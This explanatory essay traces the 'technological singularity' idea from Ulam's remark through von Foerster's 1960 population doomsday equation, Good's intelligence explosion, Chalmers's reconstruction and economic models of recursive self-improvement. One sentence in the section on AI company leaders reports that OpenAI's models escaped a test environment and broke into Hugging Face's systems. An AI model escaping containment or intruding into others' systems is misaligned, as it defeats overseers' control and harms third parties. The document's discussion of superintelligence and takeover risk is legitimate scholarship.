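# The technological singularity and human-machine hybrids in arguments about AI threat

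## What "singularity" means and how it became a claim about AI

The technological singularity is a supposed point after which humans can no longer predict or control progress, because an intelligence greater than theirs drives it. Most people who use the term today have artificial intelligence in mind, particularly *superintelligence*, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Some expect a separate machine mind, and others a *composite intelligence*, a thinking system that combines humans and machines. Writers have used both ideas to warn that humanity could lose control of its future or die out, and to promise an escape from disease and old age. The word "singularity" originally had no connection with thinking machines.

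### From mathematics to a remark about technology

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value or grows without limit. The simplest example is 1/x, which equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and has no value at x = 0. A quantity that doubles at a steady pace, such as 2^t, stays finite at every date, but one whose doubling time keeps shrinking can reach a singularity. For example, 1/(T − t) goes to infinity at time T, and a 1960 equation for world population had very nearly this form, with T in November 2026. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where density and the curvature of spacetime become infinite in the equations. They usually treat such an infinity as a sign that the equations have broken down.

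The word "singularity" came into writing about technology through an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who founded game theory and helped design the first electronic computers. He died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and the changes it brought to human life. Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

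Ulam's one-sentence account includes no mention of machine minds, no mechanism and no date, and it does not make clear which of the two men came up with the phrase. Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a December letter that he had written his first draft in haste to meet a deadline and had not yet corrected it.

The phrase "essential singularity" also has a technical meaning, which may or may not be the one intended. Near an essential singularity, a function varies so wildly that in any neighbourhood of the point, however small, it takes every possible value with at most one exception. Read that way, the phrase suggests an unpredictable future more than infinite growth. A page later, Ulam borrows from the same branch of mathematics when he compares von Neumann's way of forecasting to "analytic continuation", the extension of a function beyond the region where it is already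 known. Ulam found most of von Neumann's forecasts about the Second World War amazingly correct, but almost as soon as the war ended, von Neumann also thought another calamity extremely likely, and it did not come.

Later writers made the remark more definite. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a 2016 report for the Sapience Project, a London think tank, Amnon Eden writes that von Neumann forecast the arrival of the singularity, whereas Ulam had described only the appearance of approaching one.

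Two other people connected the idea with AI. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, later applied the word "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, most influentially in a 1993 essay. By 2020 this meaning was common enough to appear in a handbook. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020) defines the singularity entirely in terms of AI, and no longer in terms of technology in general. On his definition, systems that reach the human level could develop systems that surpass it, and from then on the development of AI is out of human control and hard to predict.

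### Three claims under one name

Müller's definition combines a claim about how machines improve with one about what humans can foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent his career warning about superintelligence, thought people should keep such claims apart. In a short 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded, he distinguished three schools of thought and gave each a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

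*Accelerating change* is the idea that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people who judge the future by the recent past will underestimate how much will change. In its strong form, the idea is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict the dates of future inventions. Yudkowsky names the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil as an advocate.

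The *event horizon* school, which Yudkowsky attributes to Vinge, is named after the boundary around a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, through AI or through brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain or send them to it), and that the resulting world will differ from ours in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that world, because knowing what a smarter mind would do requires being that smart. Yudkowsky illustrates this by arguing that anyone who could predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, could play at its level.

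The *intelligence explosion* is a loop in which intelligence produces technology that raises intelligence, and the smarter minds can then produce still better technology for raising it. When AI does the research that makes better AI, the loop is called *recursive self-improvement*. The strong claim is that the loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size. That average determines whether the process continues. If each improvement triggers half of another, the total, counting the first, is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which comes to two, and the process dies out. With nine-tenths of another, the total is ten. Above one, the sum has no finite total, and growth continues until physical limits stop it. Yudkowsky asserts that the average exceeds one, but the post contains no measurement of it.

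These are different claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others. Decades of falling computer prices are good evidence of acceleration, but they don't show whether any machine will ever improve its own design. A superhuman mind would be hard for humans to predict even if it took two centuries to build and progress never accelerated. A self-improvement loop could begin in a single laboratory after a long stagnation.

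Yudkowsky thinks that the core claims support each other but that the strong ones contradict each other. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI. This assumes that the future after superintelligence is predictable, which the event horizon school denies, and that progress keeps its old pace when much faster minds take over the work, which the intelligence explosion school denies.

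The strong event-horizon claim is also awkward for anyone who wants to warn about AI. If nothing about the world after superintelligence is predictable, then human extinction isn't either. The weak player in the chess example cannot foresee Deep Blue's moves but can still be very confident of losing to it. A warning about AI needs only this limited unpredictability, in which the AI's actions are hard to foresee but the result is fairly clear. It also needs an argument for that result, which the claim that nobody can know does not provide.

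Unlike Yudkowsky, Eden looks for what the accounts share. He concludes that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. But the physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden includes in his own survey, accepts the acceleration and superintelligence and rejects the discontinuity. Chaisson argues that on the scale of cosmic history, smarter successors would be no more important than earlier jumps in complexity.

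### A threat and a triumph

Eden also found that people use the word for two very different events. In a singularity of *artificial* superintelligence, software minds overtake humans, who stay much as they are. People often describe this as a disaster. In a singularity of *posthuman* superintelligence, humans become the superior minds through *intelligence amplification*, which means raising human ability with tools, networks or implants instead of building a separate machine mind. They change so much that they no longer count as human. People usually describe this as a triumph over disease, ageing and hunger. Eden treats the two as a race and borrows the philosopher David Pearce's question, "Will our successors be our descendants?", to ask which will win.

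Both stories assume that minds far beyond today's humans will exist within decades. The word "singularity" refers to this premise without specifying whose minds they will be. One engineer can therefore conclude that people should stop building AI, while another concludes from the same evidence that they should hurry to join with it. Supporters of *merger*, the proposal that humans join with AI through brain interfaces or by uploading their minds to computers, can even present it as a defence against the machines that the first engineer fears. Any new sign that superintelligence is near strengthens the premise of both arguments without helping to decide between them.

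The word's meaning varies just as much among people who run AI companies. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that humanity was "now, like, in the singularity" and that he expected the transition to be "hugely positive", according to Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026). He spoke days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival firm Anthropic, addressed economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting. Clark's *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026) calls it evident that the world is in the early stages of the singularity and ties the benefits of AI to foresight and restraint.

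Müller points out that the argument from superintelligence to danger needs a further premise, that great intelligence does not bring benevolence with it. Philosophers in the Kantian tradition have held that better reasoning goes with better moral understanding. Those who warn about AI reply that a mind can be extremely capable in pursuing any goal, a position known as the orthogonality thesis. Most of these warnings do not depend on an AI hating humans. Eden gives the example of the sea mink, which people hunted to extinction for their own purposes without intending to exterminate it. He adds that a posthuman superintelligence could be just as indifferent to ordinary humans as an artificial one, which weakens the assumption that machines lead to disaster and posthumans to triumph.

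The hopeful and fearful camps also share some common ground. Müller observes that writers who stress the benefits, such as Kurzweil, and writers who stress the risks, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, both sympathise with *transhumanism*, the view that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. This view affects what counts as an *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. If everyone alive gradually chose to become an upload, the biological species would disappear without anyone being killed. A transhumanist can call that a fine future for humanity, while someone who values the human body and its limits may call it the end of humanity.

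### Apocalyptic and secular arguments

People often dismiss these ideas as religion. In a post for MIRI, Yudkowsky mocks this reaction by treating it as a fourth meaning of "singularity", "geek religion", which has no thesis. An essay on a Social Science Research Council website places "AI doomers" alongside a list of more than 200 public predictions of the end of the world, most of them within Judaism, Christianity and Islam.

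The Greek word *apokalypsis* means "disclosure". It opens the biblical Book of Revelation, in which John reports a vision of what must soon take place. In modern usage, "apocalypse" mostly means catastrophe. The working definition of apocalypticism in the Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements (CDAMM) covers both belief in the impending or possible destruction of the world and belief in the radical transformation of the existing social, political or religious order. This is broad enough to include a sober estimate of the chance of nuclear war, so a narrower sense is more useful for comparing arguments. An *apocalyptic argument* is an argument for expecting an imminent break in history, a time of trial, and a transformed world for those who come through it. A *secular argument* is based on mechanisms and evidence, not revelation.

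An argument can be both secular and apocalyptic, because "secular" describes its grounds and "apocalyptic" in this sense describes its shape. Kurzweil bases his forecast that human and machine intelligence will merge around 2045 on trends in computing, but the forecast is apocalyptic in shape because it ends in deliverance from the body. Religious teaching, in turn, need not be apocalyptic. In the biblical book of Ecclesiastes, generations come and go, the earth remains, and there is nothing new under the sun. The medieval church generally discouraged excitement about an approaching end and directed attention to the fate of each soul at death.

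Scholars disputed similar comparisons in the mid-twentieth century, when several of them described communism and even the belief in progress as disguised Christian prophecy. *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, a chapter of the book *Apocalypse without God*, revives two objections from the 1960s. The political theorist Judith Shklar replied that communism promises no eternal salvation, and that historians usually get nearer the truth by drawing distinctions than by finding continuities. The philosopher Hans Blumenberg thought that people often used the comparison to make modern ideas look illegitimate. He also proposed a test based on how change happens. In Christian teaching about the end times, an event breaks into history from outside, whereas the idea of progress extends a pattern already present at every moment. Accelerating change fits the idea of progress. The intelligence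 explosion is harder to classify because it would be an abrupt break with an entirely worldly cause.

The chapter also points out that using images of catastrophe does not prove that a writer is influenced by apocalyptic religion, even though writers under that influence will probably use them. Histories of war are full of catastrophe too. Even proof of the influence would not show that the argument is false. The list of failed dates is a fair reason to distrust people who announce the end of the world, but it has no bearing on whether one improvement in AI triggers more than one other. The list also could never have included a correct prediction, because nobody would have survived to record it.

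### What to ask of a singularity argument

Five questions sort these arguments better than the word does, whoever makes them.

- **What runs away?** In Ulam's sentence it is technology and the human way of life. In the 1960 equation it is the number of people, and in Good's argument the intelligence of machines.
- **Where do humans stand?** They may be outside the new intelligence, part of it, or extinct.
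- **What remedy does the author offer?** Proposals include a halt, a slower pace, safer machines, merger and repentance. Some authors offer none.
- **What date does the author give?** Kurzweil's 2045 exposes him to failure in a way that Ulam's undated remark never exposed von Neumann.
- **What would count against it?** Smooth acceleration is in trouble if measured progress stalls. An intelligence explosion is in trouble if AI systems do much of the research and each gain still leads to less than one more.

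The declarations of 2026 are weakest on the last question. Harsh Shivam notes in *AI singularity explained* that recursive self-improvement is at least a threshold that an outsider could in principle check, and that Altman's essay of June 2025 was more careful than his podcast remark. In the essay, Altman wrote of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code with full autonomy. The claim "We are in the singularity" has no such threshold, and it is hard to think of an observation that would refute it.

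## The 1960 equation that put doomsday in November 2026

Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. On 4 November 1960, he and two of his students at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* on the growth of the human population. They calculated that the population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The reasoning behind this singularity later became an argument about AI, although the singularity itself had nothing to do with machines.

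### The assumption and the fit

Crowding usually slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each extra fly lowers the growth rate per head until the population levels off. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) accepted this for creatures that communicate poorly, but suggested that people are different because they form coalitions, and a large enough coalition acts like a single player in a game against nature. A bigger population would then be better at overcoming hazards and improving its living conditions, so its growth rate per head would rise with its size.

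To test this idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and checked that the estimates did not merely copy one another. The best-fitting curve was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent, and the date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. Because the exponent is so close to one, the formula roughly amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left.

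### Why this kind of growth reaches infinity

In exponential growth, the rate per head is a constant, a:

dN/dt = aN

This is steady doubling, which never reaches infinity. Now suppose that the rate per head rises with the population, as aN^k, with k above zero:

dN/dt = aN^(1+k)

(In the 1960 paper the letter k stands for the inverse of this exponent, which makes little difference when both are close to one.) Dividing both sides by N^(1+k) and integrating from a starting population N₀ gives

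1/N^k = 1/N₀^k − akt

The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so it reaches zero at a finite time, T = 1/(akN₀^k). The left-hand side is zero only if N is infinite. When k equals one, the solution is N = 1/(a(T − t)), which is almost exactly the 1960 formula. Mathematicians call this *hyperbolic growth*.

The doubling times show the same thing without calculus. When k is one, doubling the population also doubles its growth rate per head, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next ones take 500, 250, 125 and so on, for a total of 2,000 years. A population that started at 100 million would reach 1.6 billion after 1,875 years and become infinite 125 years later. In Yudkowsky's chain reaction, a finite sum meant that the process died out because he was adding up improvements, but this sum adds up waiting times, so a finite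 total means that infinitely many doublings fit into a limited period.

Even weak feedback is enough to make the equation's population reach infinity in a finite time. With k at 0.1, each doubling takes about 93 percent as long as the one before, and the population reaches infinity after roughly 15,000 years instead of 2,000. With k at zero, the population keeps growing but never reaches infinity.

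No real population can follow this curve to infinity. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the curve from a more general equation for positive feedback, using an approximation that fails as the singularity approaches. The infinite value is a reason to expect growth to depart from the curve before that date, but it can't be used to predict what will happen instead.

### A serious curve with a joke date

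The date was partly a joke. The estimate of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but its margin of 5.5 years is too wide to single out a day. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) quotes an account from *Science* in which von Foerster looked near the centre of the range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth, which was also his birthday.

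It is harder to tell how seriously von Foerster meant the rest. The historian Alan MacEachern (2026), who went through his papers, reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician. In an earlier version, humanity was going to "choke", before he and his students settled on "squeezed to death". Von Foerster defended the mathematics against critics in *Science*. He once wrote a withering reply to a letter that turned out to be a joke, and had to revise his reply at the last moment. MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that he doubts the three believed humanity would end that day.

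Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, which in 1960 meant cutting the average family to just over two children. They did not settle how to do this, but they mentioned other people's suggestions, such as heavy taxes on larger families. Time reported that year that von Foerster had reached his prediction with "earnest and scholarly equations" and not through a mystic's revelation. The argument was secular, and it was only partly apocalyptic because it included no transformed world for survivors.

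Others took the forecast more literally. Textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography cited the equation from the 1960s to the 1980s, usually at face value, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). As the date approached, claims that the world was about to end spread on social media, according to LatestLY's *End of the World on Friday, November 13, 2026?*. El Cronista, an Argentine newspaper, attributed the exact date to a Harvard specialist, although von Foerster worked at Illinois. On the day, Independent en Español's *Un estudio científico de 1960 predijo el fin del mundo para hoy* (2026) opened by announcing that the world was due to end that day, then explained the population forecast.

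There is little sign that many people were frightened. The comments that Briefly News' *Friday 13th Doomsday Prediction* (2026) collected from TikTok were jokes, including one that a Microsoft Outlook failure might count as the end of the world. Researchers in Vienna marked the date with a "Doomsday Conference", where AI was among the threats discussed, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026). Most popular versions left out the "if" in the paper's subtitle, which had made the forecast conditional.

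### How the forecast failed

Demographers disliked the paper from the start. Critics correctly pointed out that a population cannot double in less time than a pregnancy takes. Two years after the paper appeared, the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that events would prove its forecast unreliable in record time, but his prediction did badly, as the formula's results show.

| Year | Population from the formula | Real population | Yearly growth rate in the formula |
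|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | about 7.8 billion | 14% |
| Start of 2026 | about 205 billion | about 8.3 billion | over 100% |

The calculation is 179 billion divided by 66.87^0.99 for 1960 and by 6.87^0.99 for 2020. Pielke (2026), in *Doomsday Friday*, gets the same results. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes an October 2026 essay in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the hyperbola consistently beat conventional projections, which underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. MacEachern says the hyperbola's accuracy began to falter around 1993.

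The formula required the growth rate of the world population to keep rising, but it had peaked thirty years earlier, in the early 1960s, at a little over 2 percent a year. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The forecast continued to look accurate because the real population started above the curve and at first grew faster than the curve did, and the slowdown took decades to erase that lead.

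Growth slowed because people had fewer children. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) lists family planning, contraception, women's education, the move to cities and the fall in child mortality as reasons. Von Foerster and his students had assumed that better living conditions would keep raising the growth rate per head, but they increasingly came with smaller families. In a November 1960 letter to von Foerster, which MacEachern found in the archive, a woman in Nova Scotia argued that overpopulation would soon solve itself if women could have only the children they wanted. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

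### Yakovenko's refit

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted one divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. The data from roughly 1800 to 2000 lie close to such a line, which reaches zero in 2030, a few years after the date given by the 1960 equation.

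Yakovenko, however, finds that a much slower curve fits the data before about 1700, and that the speed of growth then quadrupled. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the massive use of fossil fuels.

After 2000 the points bend away from the line. Yakovenko therefore uses a curve that comes close to zero and turns back, so that the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. He concludes that the old forecast of infinite growth and today's alarm about low birth rates are closely connected, because the avoided singularity becomes a peak. He also suggests that the hyperbola had to fail around now because its characteristic growth time had shrunk to about the length of a human life.

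The bend is plainly visible in the data, but the steep decline is much less certain. It follows from the symmetry of the function Yakovenko chose, in which the population falls after 2030 much as it rose before. Losing 2.4 billion people in 32 years would require an average of 75 million more deaths than births every year. The United Nations, by contrast, projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, and its estimate for 2026 is already slightly above Yakovenko's maximum. (He fitted the World Bank's figures, which are a little lower.)

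*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* instead puts the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, and *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a date around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17. The 5.5-year margin in the 1960 paper covered the scatter of the data around one type of curve, but not the possibility that growth would stop following that curve.

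### Could AI restart the loop?

The blogger Scott Alexander thought the failure of the population forecast explained why an economic singularity had not happened either. In an essay that the SSC Podcast (2019) released as a recording that April, he called his argument very speculative and credited most of the good ideas to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

The argument begins with a feedback loop. For most of history, better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas for improving technology, so both population and economic output accelerated. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that world output from the year 1 to 1973 followed an even steeper hyperbola than population did. According to Alexander, the acceleration stopped around 1960 because extra wealth no longer produced extra people. Instead, it produced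 machines such as tractors, which can do a farmer's work but cannot invent anything.

AI could restore the link between wealth and the number of researchers if money can buy AI systems that do research and the research earns more money. The systems would not need to be smarter than people, so long as their number could keep growing with the money available. Alexander expected some other bottleneck to stop the process eventually, but perhaps only after a period of extremely fast change.

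One weak point is Alexander's claim that observers in almost any era, even ancient Egypt, could have extended the economic trend and arrived at the early twenty-first century. Birchenall's population example suggests otherwise, because someone in 200 BCE who extended the trends since the Neolithic would have expected today's population by the year 1000. The break Yakovenko finds around 1700 is also evidence against a single law of growth. A loop may still have operated since then, but three centuries are much weaker evidence for it than all of human history.

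The timing is also a problem for Alexander's explanation. If ideas depend on the number of people, the economy should have kept accelerating until about 1993, when the population fell behind the formula. Fewer births in 1965 could not have reduced the number of working scientists before the late 1980s. Alexander partly anticipates this. He notes that population growth slowed earlier in the rich countries where most inventions come from, that a rising share of people became researchers, and that discoveries became harder to make. These points may rescue his explanation, but the last would also affect AI researchers.

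The link from money to research also has to be strong enough that each doubling of AI research makes the next doubling faster, which means k in the equation above must be greater than zero. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on the same condition. If discoveries become harder quickly enough to cancel the extra effort, k is zero and growth is only exponential. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* shows that equations linking population, capital and research can produce runaway growth even when population alone would not. That makes Alexander's loop mathematically possible, but it does not establish the value of k for AI. According to Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione*, Birchenall cautions that with AI, as with population, rapid progress today, even if real, does not inevitably lead to ever-faster growth.

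Still, two of the limits on human population would be weaker for AI. A new person takes about two decades to become a researcher, whereas a company can copy a trained program as soon as it has a computer to run it on, though chips and power stations take longer to build. The human loop also broke because hundreds of millions of families wanted fewer children for their own reasons. A company that earns more by running more AI systems has the opposite incentive, so if technical bottlenecks did not slow the loop, companies or governments would have to choose to slow it.

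## I. J. Good's intelligence explosion argument of 1965 and its objections

The statistician I. J. Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, discussed at length how the brain stores memory and meaning, because he thought that designers would need to understand more about human thought. The passage that people still quote is only a few lines long. It has four steps:

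1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought such a machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that does not refute his argument, which concerns what would happen once the machine existed.

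Good's definition compares the machine with a single person, whereas large teams build computers. A machine could outdo any single engineer and still design worse machines than the whole industry does. Running many copies of it would probably close that gap.

The fourth step has a bigger gap. Even if every machine could design a better one, as Good expected, the process would die out like Yudkowsky's weak chain reaction if each gain were half the size of the last. To get an explosion, Good also needed a reason to think that the gains would not shrink. The AI researcher Toby Walsh uses this pattern against the argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He expected machines to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years but doubted that their intelligence would then increase explosively.

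### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the missing parts. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

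1. There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain seems to be a machine, and people will probably be able to emulate it eventually. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

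Whether the second premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods, such as brain emulation, cannot easily be extended to produce greater intelligence, because a more accurate emulation is not a more intelligent one. Chalmers expects that a learning algorithm could be improved soon after it had produced a human-level system, and that this would be enough to reach AI+. Walsh replies that finding better learning algorithms has been neither quick nor easy.

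The third premise is Good's argument. To support it, Chalmers relies on the *proportionality thesis*, that any increase in a system's intelligence brings a proportional increase in its ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design one that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one kind of machine, and only long enough to reach superintelligence.

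Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples could include wars, resource shortages, laws against the research, or lack of interest. Good (1962) had already noted that a selfish machine might not want to design a better machine to replace it, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

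Chalmers considered human or machine motives the most likely things to prevent an intelligence explosion, but he was not sure people would manage to stop AI research. When he discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not block the research, because another country might then develop the technology first.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

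The proportionality thesis leaves out how much work each new generation takes. Economists deal with this by replacing intelligence with a level of technology, A, and following the research effort, R, that goes into raising it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies a standard equation of this kind to AI. Without its constant, it is

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

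The parameter λ describes how much extra research effort speeds up progress. When λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. When λ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The parameter β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same research effort produces.

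As long as people do the research, R depends mostly on how many researchers there are. If AI takes over the work, better AI also means more research effort. In the simplest case R equals A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, A^(λ−β). This is the 1960 population equation with λ − β in place of k. As A grows, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays constant if the two are equal, which makes growth exponential.

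Suppose that A starts at 1 and initially grows 50 percent a year. In the first case, λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so the growth rate is 50 percent times the square root of A. In the second case, λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so the growth rate is 50 percent divided by the square root of A.

| Level of A | Growth rate if λ = 1, β = 0.5 | Years to get there | Growth rate if λ = 0.5, β = 1 | Years to get there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
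| 1 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 100% | 2 | 25% | 4 |
| 16 | 200% | 3 | 12.5% | 12 |
| 100 | 500% | 3.6 | 5% | 36 |

In the first case the formula reaches infinity after four years, although real growth would hit some limit before then. In the second case A grows a hundredfold within a working lifetime and keeps growing, but without an explosion. So if λ is smaller than β, superintelligence could still arrive, and people would have decades to prepare for it.

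### What the estimates show

The two parameters, λ and β, are hard to measure separately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that research may slow because researchers crowd one another or because easy ideas run short, and the data rarely show which. Economists therefore usually estimate the ratio r = λ/β, which is the number of times AI technology doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. Growth accelerates if r is above one.

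*GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of automation, sets λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32, based on an earlier estimate that r is about 1.25 for software. With these values, growth accelerates quite gently, because each doubling of A raises the growth rate by less than 6 percent.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed that high after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But the estimates are very uncertain and come from a period when people did the research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise concludes that returns may be high enough for runaway growth in software, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

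Tadepalli thinks research effort should not be treated as a single quantity, because if only the total mattered, enough first-year computer science students could outperform the best AI researcher. He therefore separates *efficiency*, the research output that AI gets from a given amount of computing power, from *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Greater efficiency is like adding automated researchers, who eventually have to wait for people to finish the remaining tasks. Greater capability leaves people fewer tasks but spreads the same computing power over more work. An explosion therefore requires the returns on both to be above one.

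Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and the return on efficiency at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations. The uncertainty arises mainly because existing estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of about ten.

These figures concern what could happen as AI takes over more of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) conclude from a rough calculation that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger.

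### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the claim that rapid growth would then continue until they far surpassed it. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that more intelligent researchers would still face this problem, because it arises from the growing difficulty of the remaining discoveries rather than from any lack of ability.

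Chalmers has little evidence that AI research is different. He argues that a 10 percent gain would probably lead to breakthroughs, and then to a further gain of well over 10 percent. His example is Turing, whose advantage in design ability over an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little historical support.

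Still, diminishing returns do not by themselves prevent an explosion. In the growth equation, ideas become harder to find whenever β is above zero, yet growth accelerates as long as λ is larger than β. In one of Thorstad's own examples, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or more than 21 times, while research on chips became eighteen times less productive. Research effort had to double only about four times to sustain this growth. Transistor counts therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of research effort, far more than the one doubling that an explosion requires.

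Transistors, however, don't do research, and their number is a poor measure of what a computer can do. The example shows only that research productivity can fall steeply even when r is high. The same fall is a bigger problem for Nick Bostrom's argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom calculates how fast a system improves by dividing the effort spent on improving it by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The calculation assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Bostrom defends this by imagining that machines double in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and progress in software. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant.

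In the notation above, Bostrom's assumption amounts to setting β to zero, so that ideas never become harder to find. Thorstad is right that the history of computer chips contradicts this assumption, but an explosion can also happen without it, for example when β is 0.32 and λ is 0.4.

Yudkowsky (2013) offers a different reply in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, arguing that the outcome depends on the returns from "cognitive reinvestment", or using intelligence to get more intelligence. He describes a low-return "fizzle", in which exponentially more computing power produces only steady gains, so that even millions of artificial von Neumanns would accomplish little more than one. He cites human evolution as evidence against this. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not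 become exponentially harder for evolution to produce. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to improve its own hardware and software.

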